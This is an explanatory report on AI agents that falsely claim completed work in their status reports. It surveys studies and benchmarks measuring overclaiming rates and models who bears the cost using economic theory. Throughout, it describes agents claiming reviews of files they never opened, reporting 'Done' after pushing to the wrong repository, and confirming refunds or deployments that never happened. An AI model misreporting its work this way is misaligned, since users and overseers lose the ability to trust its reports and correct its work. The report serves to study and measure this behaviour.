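# Who bears the cost when AI agents overclaim completed work

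## What is overclaiming, and who can end up paying for it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a database. An agent asked to fix a program, for example, opens files, edits them, runs tests and sends the changes to wherever the project is stored. When it stops, it writes its user a status report, which is a message about what it did and what state the work is in. An overclaim is a statement in that report that the agent has done, checked or delivered work, when the agent's own records contradict or do not support the statement. Overclaims waste time and money, and the person who reads the false report is not always the one who bears the loss.

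The most important of those records is the transcript, which contains the full sequence of the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it issued) and the results. The transcript is separate from the outcome, which is the state of the world once the agent has finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

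### Why users rely on the report

Delegation loses much of its point if the user has to retrace every step in the transcript instead of reading the report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how software developers now hand off a task, go away and come back to a report. In "vibe coding", people say what they want in ordinary language and give the resulting code only minimal review. Agents also rely on earlier reports. An agent that resumes a long job in a fresh session starts from the notes from earlier sessions, so later work can build on a false line in those notes.

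Developers who do check tend to look for shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. All 17 used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at the same large technology company, so the findings describe practised users in well-resourced firms. Beginners probably don't check more thoroughly.

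### What counts as an overclaim

Researchers define the problem slightly differently. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents sets of files to review and compared each final response with the transcript. They count an overclaim when the response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file the agent never opened. Yang and colleagues study a broader category, "unfaithful reporting", which also includes unsupported claims and mistaken explanations of why a program malfunctions.

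It makes sense to count unsupported claims as overclaiming here, because acting on one carries much the same risk as acting on a false one. One agent in the material Yang and colleagues examined ran a code-checking tool and filtered its output down to a single summary line, which recorded that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." The line showed that a check had run but not that it had found nothing wrong, and later validation turned up a formatting error.

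An omission is less explicit than an overclaim. Suppose an agent has 40 files to review and opens 30. If it writes that it reviewed all 40, it has overclaimed. If it delivers a confident list of findings and never mentions the other ten, that is an omission, because it leaves out the gap without stating outright that the work is complete. Smyth and colleagues call both misleading but count them separately. An agent that writes "I read 30 of the 40 files" has done neither. Its work is just as incomplete, but the user knows about the gap and can decide whether it matters.

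Bad work is also different from overclaiming. An agent may report that it changed a tax calculation and did not test it, and the calculation may turn out to be wrong. The user then has a bug and a truthful report. An agent can also fix a bug properly but falsely claim that it ran a set of tests. A study of AI errors in general will count the wrong tax calculation and miss the false claim about the tests, so evidence about errors cannot replace evidence about false reports.

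An agent can overclaim without intending to deceive. Researchers who study strategic deception typically give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. Smyth and colleagues put no such pressure on their agents, and their criterion for overclaiming does not depend on motive. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article on the engineering blog of the software company Salesforce, Banerjee explains that an agent with identical code and instructions may issue a tool call in one run and, in the next, only write that it did. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards work that looks complete without reliably distinguishing it from work that is complete, though they did not test this. Whatever the cause, one can identify an overclaim by comparing the report with the records, and the person who relied on the report is no better off if the agent did not intend to deceive.

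### A push to the wrong repository

A case from Yang and colleagues shows how the harm from overclaiming builds up, but following it requires a few software terms. A repository stores a software project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of changes within it, and a fork is a contributor's own copy of the whole repository. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch's changes into the project. To "push" is to send finished changes to a repository, where other people can see them.

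The user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request, which drew its changes from a branch in a contributor's fork. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed a new branch to the project's main repository instead of updating the one in the fork, so the pull request was unchanged. Up to this point, the only spending was on computation, and most of that was not wasted because the merged code was sound enough to use later.

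The user then looked at the pull request, saw that it still showed conflicts with the rest of the project, and questioned the report. Finding the problem took the user's attention. The 225 tests could not have found it because they examined the code and did not check where the code went. A developer who took passing tests as a guarantee would have accepted the work.

The agent then used more computation to check which branch the pull request was tracking and try another push, this time to the branch name it expected. That push gave the agent information but didn't update the pull request. Eventually the agent worked out that it had been sending the changes to the main repository instead of the fork. It added the fork as a destination, fetched the relevant reference from it and pushed the merged code there. A last check showed that the pull request now pointed to the right version and was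 ready to merge.

The user had to give the task more attention, and both the user and anyone else who needed the pull request waited longer. Whoever held the account with the agent's supplier paid for the extra computation. Yang and colleagues give no separate time or token figures for this case, so we can't tell how large these losses were.

The word "Done" also wasn't responsible for all of the repair work. Suppose the agent had reported that it had merged the changes, that the tests passed, and that it had pushed to a new branch but had not confirmed that the pull request had changed. Somebody would still have had to get the code into the fork, because that work was unfinished. The overclaim meant that the user also had to discover the gap without help, and might not have looked.

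### The four costs

Verification cost is the time and money spent finding out whether a status report is true. Even an accurate report has this cost, because the reader can't know in advance that it is accurate. The cost varies widely by task. Someone can confirm that a pull request exists by glancing at a web page, but checking that an agent read 40 files means going through the transcript or reading the files, which is close to doing the job again.

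Rework is correcting, finishing or redoing work that the agent delivered as complete. In the wrong-repository case, the agent did the rework itself after the user complained, but in other cases a person does it.

Wasted computation is the processing that went into unusable work and its repair. The failed second push is an example. Suppliers commonly measure computation in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

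Undetected loss is the harm that follows when someone accepts a false report and acts on it. In a hypothetical example from Banerjee, a customer-service agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund, and the customer leaves satisfied. The agent never called the refund tool, and the invoice is still open. Yang and colleagues describe a real case that could have caused the same kind of loss. After sending out a fix, an agent reported that a production system was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version, and the fix was not yet running.

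Spending more on verification generally reduces losses from undetected false reports, so the two costs need to be judged together. Their total depends on how often reports are false and how often someone catches the false ones.

### The possible payers

Several parties can bear the cost when an agent overclaims. The model provider trains the underlying model and sells access to it. The agent vendor sells the agent product, and may also be the model provider. The deploying firm uses the agent in its operations. The table shows how a cost can reach each party.

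| Party | How the cost can reach it |
|---|---|
| User | Time spent checking, objecting and repairing; usage charges on a personal account |
| Co-worker or reviewer | Time spent checking or fixing work that a colleague passed on with its report |
| Deploying firm | Wages for all of that time, the usage bill, and compensation to customers |
| The firm's customers | Money or service that they believe they have received and have not |
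| Agent vendor | Support work, refunds, cancelled subscriptions, or no fee where payment depends on a result |
| Model provider | Computation that it cannot charge for, and lost business |
| Insurer | Losses that a policy covers |

The cost of a single false report can pass between many of the parties on this list. In the refund example, the customer loses money first. If the customer notices and complains, the deploying firm pays staff to resolve the complaint and still owes the refund. The firm may then try to recover some of its loss from the vendor or an insurer, though it may not succeed. If the customer never notices, the loss stays with the customer.

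In software work, overclaiming usually affects the user first. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents for every kind of breakdown between developer and agent, including inaccurate reports. Most breakdowns wasted effort and reduced trust but did no lasting damage to the system, because developers dealt with the problems as they happened. But the analysis includes only breakdowns to which a developer visibly objected, so it leaves out any false report that everybody believed. The finding is therefore good evidence on verification and rework, but very weak evidence on undetected loss. Tang and colleagues also doubt that continuous review by developers can keep up as agents take on longer jobs in the background. If they are right, more false reports will get past the user and reach someone further down the table.

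### Moral hazard

Economists use the term moral hazard for the weakened incentive to take care when someone else bears the cost and cannot observe the effort. In the standard example, a driver with full car insurance may become a little more careless. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular introduction to the research behind that year's economics prize, traces the problem to two conditions: the parties' interests conflict, and nobody can perfectly observe what the other side does. The problem disappears if either condition is absent. For example, an insurer that could see every careless act could fully cover true accidents and refuse to pay for recklessness.

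With AI agents, the party that may become less careful is a company or a person, not the software. A vendor decides how much to spend on making status reports accurate. The buyer cannot see that effort, and if the buyer also pays for the checking and repairs, the vendor has less reason to spend. The same thing can happen inside a firm when an employee forwards an agent's work unread, which saves the employee's time but takes up the reviewer's. However, a vendor has a reason to take care if it expects misled customers to leave. Transcripts also help if the buyer has access to them and somebody reads them. Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed independently in 1979 that an optimal contract ties payment to every outcome that may carry information about what the other party did, and a transcript carries a great deal of that information.

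### Credence goods

Sometimes the buyer cannot judge a service even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for such services in 1973, and car repair is one example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the advice to ask a mechanic who replaces a part to put the old one in the trunk, so that the mechanic cannot charge for a replacement that never happened. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a car with a leaking cooler. The mechanic may change only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler (undertreatment), fit a new cooler when a gasket would do (overtreatment), or fit a gasket and bill for a cooler (overcharging). *The effect of priming on fraud*, a field experiment, also counts billing for a service the seller never supplied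 as overcharging. This is the closest everyday equivalent to an AI agent falsely reporting that work is done.

The comparison fits some tasks better than others. The pull request was hardly a credence good, since anyone who opened the page could see that it had not changed. A review of 40 files comes much closer, because a short list of defects looks the same whether the agent read everything and found little or skipped ten files. The transcript then serves as evidence of the work, like the old cooler in the trunk. The motive also differs, since a mechanic who bills for a part he never installed knows it, whereas a vendor usually doesn't know that a particular report is false.

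Economic theory offers buyers two main protections. Verifiability means that the buyer can establish which service the seller provided. Liability makes the seller answerable for an inadequate repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that either can be enough to keep sellers honest if customers are alike and it is impractical to get the diagnosis from one seller and the repair from another. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments in which language models played both the buyers and the expert sellers. In one-off dealings, only liability solved the problem, partly because the model buyers placed no trust in the sellers. By contrast, many human buyers of agent services accept the agent's report and move on to the next task.

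## How often do agents report work they have not done?

Published rates of false reporting by AI agents range from 1.8% to 80.4%. These figures are compatible because the studies covered different kinds of work and used different denominators. For example, one rate is a share of all sessions, while another is a share of only the unfinished jobs.

### Reviews of many files

The highest figure comes from OverclaimBench, the file-review test that Smyth and colleagues built. Two of its five tasks involve documents: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready to ship. The researchers ran each task 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which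 left 1,140 runs.

Some earlier tests broke a tool or hid a file to see whether the agent would admit the problem. In this study, every task was feasible. The files were short enough for each model to take in at once, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

The rule for deciding whether an agent had looked at a file was lenient. A file counted as "touched" if a tool result showed the agent at least one line that appeared in no other file in the set. A search result quoting such a line was enough, but a filename alone was not. Lines read by a subagent, a helper to which the main agent hands part of the job, also counted. Even under this rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%).

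The rule also misses false reports from agents that read only part of each file. An agent that saw one line of every file and claimed to have read them all in full would not count as overclaiming. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs, and in 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines.

A language model then compared each report with the list of untouched files. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed full coverage. In another 213 (27.5%), it didn't mention the gap. These two groups make up the 80.4% of incomplete runs with misleading reports. In the other 152, the agent said it had not covered everything.

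The 80.4% covers only incomplete reviews. A user who receives a report doesn't know whether the review was complete, so the more relevant figure for them is the 54.6% of all 1,140 runs that ended in a misleading report. At most 988 runs produced a report that mentioned no gap: the 366 that touched every file and the 622 that ended in a misleading report. At least 63% of the reports that mentioned no gap therefore came from a review that had skipped something.

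The models differed widely, as these results from Smyth and colleagues show.

| Model | Touched every file | Misleading, among incomplete runs | Explicit false claim, among incomplete runs | Misleading, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75.5% | 73.6% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 82.7% | 64.0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 94.9% | 57.6% | 56% |
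| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90.2% | 34.1% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96.2% | 56.4% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 75.6% | 9.8% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65.0% | 51.7% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85.1% | 62.7% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82.5% | 73.7% | 47% |

The models rank differently depending on the column. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest explicit false claims, but it usually didn't mention the files it had left out, and it misled users as often as Claude Sonnet 5 did. Claude Fable 5 finished more reviews than Claude Opus 5 but admitted fewer gaps, so their results in the last column are close. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to admit it when they left files out. Most models had 100 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

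Delegating to subagents didn't prevent misleading reports either. Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation in 1,200 further runs with six of the models. Requiring it raised the share of complete reviews, but when delegated reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

To measure how often incomplete reviews missed something important, the team planted one to four defects in each set of files and checked whether the final report mentioned them. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times as many, and those that didn't mention the skipped files missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

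Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The false claim did not cause the misses, but it removed the warning that would have prompted the user to look again. The factor of 1.8 is rough because it pools tasks whose defects were not equally hard to find.

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have skewed the comparison between models.

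### Ordinary coding sessions

The main source on everyday work is *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. Three research teams have used it to measure false reporting, but they studied many of the same sessions, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each session that had a usable one, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared every claim in a report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and a second verified the result. They faulted a claim only if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone was not enough.

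Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24% of their sample. Of those, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. A typical report makes several claims. In a later test on 409 of these reports, the team could settle 2,356 claims, nearly six per report. A report can therefore count toward the 37.24% because of one wrong detail among several accurate statements. However, the team never counted a claim as unfaithful if the records could not settle it, which lowers the figure. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

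To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, the team sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had conceded. A few claims fitted more than one category.

- **Overstated task success (69.3%).** The agent announced a result that its work did not deliver. One agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The user's search page still asked for 100.
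- **Misreported observations (13.3%).** The agent got a number, an action or a check result wrong. One reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 when it had grown to 10.
- **Faulty technical explanations (12.4%).** The agent stated an unproven cause or a false rule as fact. One claimed that a tool never prints its closing message in trial mode, and the user produced trial-mode output that contained the message.
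- **Misattributed evidence (8.3%).** The agent credited real work to the wrong place or version. One reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

Overstated success is the category closest to the everyday idea of claiming that unfinished work is done. Agents usually exaggerated the results of real work rather than inventing work. In 56 of the 339 claims, for example, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin's start-up against a stand-in for the real program and wrongly assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging.

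The 69.3% figure may be too high for false reports in general, because it includes only problems that users noticed. Users are more likely to notice a feature that fails in front of them than a false account of which files an agent read. Some of the 162 reports may also contain only faulty explanations of how software behaves, with no claim about work done, and these are not overclaims under the definition used here.

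The second team, at the research organisation Transluce, judged whole sessions instead of single reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* defines "overselling" as giving the user a materially rosier picture of the work than the transcript supports. A language model applied that definition to 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and found overselling in 34.7% of them. It rated the overselling as severe in 1.8% of all sessions.

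A case counted as severe only if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or involved flagrant conduct, such as inventing a human approval. The team applied the label only where the transcript alone could prove the case. Without the full code, they often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered, so the other 32.9% probably includes some harmful cases. They also found it hard to catch agents that misled by leaving things out. The 1.8% is therefore a cautious count. It doesn't measure how often false claims caused financial loss, because a flagrant one counted as severe even if the user caught it before it did any damage.

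The team ran the same judge on 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions and found overselling in 5.7% and severe overselling in 0.1%. The public rate was about six times the in-house rate, but the cause is unclear because the users, projects and models may all have differed. A firm that adopts another's figure could be wrong by a similar factor in either direction.

The 34.7% from Transluce and the 37.24% from Yang and colleagues are close, although one team relied on a language model and the other on human readers. This makes it less likely that either figure is just a result of the method used. The SWE-chat developers may still be unusual, since they chose to publish their logs.

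### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues counted only breakdowns that a developer visibly objected to. They used a language model to find candidates in their sessions, 5,785 of which came from SWE-chat. A second pass removed candidates that the conversation did not support, cutting the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of those left and judged 93% to be genuine.

Agents inaccurately reported what they had done in 22.58% of the 16,118 breakdowns. This was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). The categories overlap, and in more than a quarter of the cases of inaccurate reporting, the agent had broken an instruction and then reported that it had complied.

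The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false reports. A rough conversion gives about 3,640 inaccurate reports in 20,574 sessions, or 18 per 100 sessions, though some sessions contain several. That is well below the 34.7% of sessions in which Transluce found overselling. Differences in methods and in the mix of sessions must explain some of the gap, but there would also be a gap if developers didn't object to many of the false reports.

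Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per developer message fell, while the share of breakdowns that involved inaccurate reporting rose. The rising share does not necessarily mean that false reports became more frequent. For example, 1,000 messages might once have led to 100 breakdowns, 20 of them involving false reports. If 1,000 messages now lead to 60 breakdowns, 15 of them involving false reports, the share has risen from 20% to 25% even though the number of false reports has fallen.

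The rise in share may also partly reflect developers moving from agents inside code editors to agents run from the command line. Inaccurate reporting made up more of the breakdowns on the command line (26.66%) than in editors (20.36%), and the command-line sessions cluster in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

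### Customer service and office work

Outside coding, researchers usually compare what the agent tells a customer with the state of a database afterwards. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) does this for 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a public benchmark, covering an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

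The database check failed 1,730 conversations. Advani sorted these by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as honest failures. By this test, 616 (35.6%) were false successes, 753 were honest failures and 361 were unclear. The share of false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

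Most conversations succeeded, so the risk to any one customer was lower. False successes made up 6.2% of all 9,876 conversations. The rate was about 10% for the airline and the shop and 0.4% for the telecoms company. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of things for itself, and Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims. The benchmark has only one such setting, so other differences between the tasks could explain the lower rate.

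The method can count bad work as a false report because it relies on the agent's wording and the final result, without confirming that the agent skipped the action it named. An agent that cancelled the wrong booking and truthfully reported a cancellation could count as a false success. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they checked, which suggests that the sorting was mostly sound.

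Advani's largest figure, 75.8%, comes from a second benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. It covers 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded its own verdict of success or failure, and excludes two agent designs that always record success. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, so the figure is poor evidence about agents on sale now.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a hotel guest who asks an agent for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field in the booking record is still empty, and the guest only finds out at check-in. ThinkingBox, a test of office and service work, detects such cases by inspecting the records after each run. It includes 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support.

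The accompanying paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), reports the fullest results, covering 18 models with 20 attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5 came first, completing 66.50% of single attempts and succeeding on all 20 attempts for 47.53% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, so a buyer who watched one successful demonstration would learn very little about its reliability.

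These figures are completion rates. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a clean ending was weak evidence that the work was finished. They did not count how many of those runs ended with a false report.

Microsoft sorts failures in an earlier set of 12 models by their main cause and attributes 7.9% to the quality of the final response. That figure does not measure the rate of false reports, because each failed run is assigned only one main cause. If an agent hits a tool error and then tells the customer that all is well, the run may be counted under tool errors, which account for 77.5% of failures.

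### Newer models

The evidence from real use is already becoming outdated. The SWE-chat sessions in Tang and colleagues' study date from January to April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged. OverclaimBench covers the next generation of models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but not GPT-6 Astra.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robotics benchmark, tested agents on writing code to control a simulated two-armed robot. Agents had three attempts at each of 25 tasks. They ended an attempt by declaring the task done, and a hidden program checked the result. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% of its failed attempts when it ran in the researchers' own software and 26.8% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

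These percentages come from small numbers. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts, so its 15.0% represents three false claims. The two Claude set-ups made 13 and 11. GPT-6 Astra made false claims in 4% of all attempts, and the Claude set-ups did so in 17% and 15%. GPT-6 Astra made fewer false claims largely because it failed less often, and three cases are too few to show that it is more likely to admit failure. A false report can also be an honest mistake, as when a robot controller misjudges a camera image and concludes that a cup is on its shelf. That differs from claiming to have read an unopened file, where the agent's own records contradict the claim.

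Better models should produce fewer false reports because they finish more of their work. It is less clear whether they have become more honest about the work they don't finish. OpenAI tried to curb the kind of false claims its o3 model had made by adding impossible tasks to its training and rewarding models for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models, released later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. OverclaimBench did not include o3, so the training may have reduced the problem without solving it.

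### Which figure to use

The studies would count the same event differently. Suppose an agent makes a small correction to a program and reports that all tests pass without having run them. Yang and colleagues would count the report as unfaithful. Transluce would count the session as oversold, but probably not severely. Tang and colleagues would count it only if the developer objected. It could not be part of the 80.4%, which covers only file reviews that left something out.

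The right figure for a buyer depends on the decision.

| Decision | Starting figure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept a long review that mentions no gaps | At least 63% of such reports followed an incomplete review (Smyth and colleagues) | Five demanding tasks |
| How many routine coding reports will need some correction | 37.24% of reports (Yang and colleagues) | Includes minor errors; open-source projects only |
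| How many coding sessions could call for an urgent response | 1.8% of public sessions, 0.1% of in-house ones (Transluce) | Includes flagrant claims that did no damage |
| How much of developers' frustration better reporting could remove | 22.58% of visible breakdowns (Tang and colleagues) | Leaves out false reports that nobody challenged |
| How often a customer may hear a false confirmation | About 10% of airline and shop conversations (Advani) | Simulated customers; older models |

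The 80.4% figure has a narrower use, for a buyer who already knows or strongly suspects that an agent tends to leave large reviews unfinished and wants to know whether the gaps will show in its reports. In OverclaimBench they usually didn't, so such a buyer needs another way to measure coverage, such as a list of opened files taken from the transcript.

A firm that already uses agents is likely to learn more from a sample of its own agents' reports than from any published rate. About 90 reports chosen at random would be enough to estimate a rate near 37% to within ten percentage points. That sample would be far too small to measure severe cases. If these occur in 1.8% of sessions, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that 90 sessions would contain none, and the firm could easily conclude that it had no serious problem.

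## How does a false report turn into a cost?

A user can pay to check an agent's reports or accept the risk that some are false. A short calculation shows when checking is worth the money and how much false reports add to the user's costs.

### The cost of one task

The calculation has six inputs. The values are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
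|---|---|---|
| c | Chance that the agent completes the task | 0.8 |
| q | Share of incomplete tasks that the agent reports as done | 0.8 or 0.1 |
| v | Cost of checking one report | $30 |
| d | Chance that a check catches a false report | 0.9 |
| r | Cost of repairing a task that the user knows is incomplete | $60 |
| L | Total loss if the user accepts a false report | $500 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent always reports a complete task as done and checks never flag a complete task as incomplete. If the agent reports that a task is incomplete, the user repairs it without checking it first.

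Take an agent with a q of 0.8 and give it 100 tasks. It completes 80 and reports them as done. It also reports 16 of the 20 incomplete tasks as done and admits to the other four. The user receives 96 "done" reports, of which 16, or one in six, are false. In general, the false share of "done" reports is:

f = (1 − c)q / (c + (1 − c)q)

A check catches a false report with probability d, and each catch replaces the loss L with the smaller repair cost r. Checking therefore pays when:

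v < f × d × (L − r)

For this agent, the right-hand side is 1/6 × 0.9 × $440, or $66. A check costs $30, so the user should check every "done" report. An agent with a q of 0.1 sends two false reports among 82. Checking one of its reports saves an average of $9.66, less than the check costs, so its user should accept the reports unchecked.

| Per 100 tasks | q = 0.8, user checks every "done" report | q = 0.1, user accepts every "done" report |
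|---|---|---|
| Checks | $2,880 | $0 |
| Repairs | $1,104 | $1,080 |
| Undetected losses | $800 | $1,000 |
| Total | $4,784 | $2,080 |
| Average per task | $47.84 | $20.80 |

Both agents complete 80% of their tasks, so the $27.04 gap comes only from differences in their reporting. The more honest agent's user has slightly larger undetected losses, because nobody looks for its two false reports. That user's total cost is still much lower, because they don't pay for 96 checks.

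With these inputs, checking every task saves money once q exceeds about 33%. Below that point, each percentage point of q adds 88 cents to the average cost of a task. Above it, each point adds only about 15 cents, because the user is already checking everything and catches most of the extra false reports. A vendor that cut q from 80% to 40% would save its customers only $5.92 a task. A further cut from 40% to 10% would save them $21.12, mostly because they could stop checking. Buyers may see little benefit from more honest reporting until it is good enough to rely on.

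They also have to know that it is good enough. A user who wrongly believed that the first agent had a q of 0.1 would accept all its reports and lose $82.40 a task.

Whether a report is worth checking depends as much on the size of the potential loss as on the agent's honesty. If L were $200, neither agent's reports would be worth checking, while at $5,000 both agents' would be. It can therefore make sense to accept an agent's report on a draft memo without checking it, but to fully check the same agent's report on a change to a payments system.

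A higher completion rate can let more false reports through. Suppose the first agent improves until it completes 95% of its tasks but still reports 80% of its failures as done. Only 4% of its "done" reports are now false, so the user should stop checking, and the average cost falls to $20.60. But four false reports in every 100 tasks now get past the user, compared with 1.6 when the agent was worse and the user checked everything. The user is better off overall, but anyone else who relies on the work encounters more false reports.

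Real users seem to respond to the same inputs that determine f, even though they don't calculate it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, describes research on people who accept incorrect AI output. Participants engaged more with the task when verification took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more noticeable. The guide includes the caveat that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks.

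### False reports make true ones more expensive

In the first example, the user spends $28.80 a task on checks, $24.00 of which goes to confirming true reports of complete work. An agent with the same ability that always reported its work accurately would cost the user $12 a task, all of it for repairs. Overclaiming adds $35.84 a task, and two-thirds of that is spent checking true reports.

The user can't tell the true reports from the false ones in advance, so this cost is hard to avoid. It can also recur. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author does the work of structuring an argument once, while every later reader who needs to verify it has to reconstruct it. Three colleagues who separately check the same status report spend $90 in total, even if the report was accurate.

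False reports can make true ones less valuable, just as bad used cars can hurt the sellers of good ones. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how this happens with cars. An owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

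In one version of Akerlof's example, put into dollars, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. At $750, the cars on offer are worth an average of $562.50 to buyers, so nobody pays that either. No cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives away as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

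Suppose half the agents on the market have a q of 0.8, half have a q of 0.1, and buyers can't tell them apart. The average q is 0.45, so buyers should check everything. Work from the more honest agent then costs them $37.48 a task instead of $20.80. Its vendor did nothing to cause the extra $16.68, and can't charge more for honest reporting that buyers can't see. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts such a "lemons market for agentic labor", in which cheap, unaudited agents crowd out carefully verified ones.

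This outcome is less likely when buyers are large and use an agent repeatedly. Someone may buy one used car in five years, but a firm can receive hundreds of status reports in a week and check a sample. Akerlof also described institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers know which seller to avoid. But a customer who never learns that an agent skipped ten files has no reason to invoke a guarantee or change brands. A vendor can also change the underlying model without changing the product's name, so a reputation earned by one version may not apply to the next.

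### Which reports to check

Economists have studied a similar problem in lending. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes an entrepreneur who raises money for a project and is the only one who sees what it earns. The investor can learn the truth only through a costly audit. If repayments varied with unaudited earnings, the entrepreneur would report whatever figure led to the smallest payment, so the repayment without an audit has to be a fixed sum. Under certain assumptions, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The entrepreneur either pays the fixed sum and is not audited, or reports that the project has done badly and is audited.

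An investor audits bad news from a borrower because bad news lets the borrower pay less. The user of an AI agent needs to audit good news instead, because a false "done" leads the user to stop checking the work. When the agent admits failure, the user already knows the work needs repair.

A borrower who expects an audit gains nothing by lying, so audits also deter false reports. A user's checks only catch them, because an agent's q generally stays the same whether or not a particular user checks its reports. Townsend showed that random audits can work better than fixed ones, because the threat can keep a borrower honest even if the investor carries out only some of the audits. A user whose agent doesn't respond to the threat can't save money this way. If a check costs $30 and saves an average of $66, each skipped check loses the user an average of $36.

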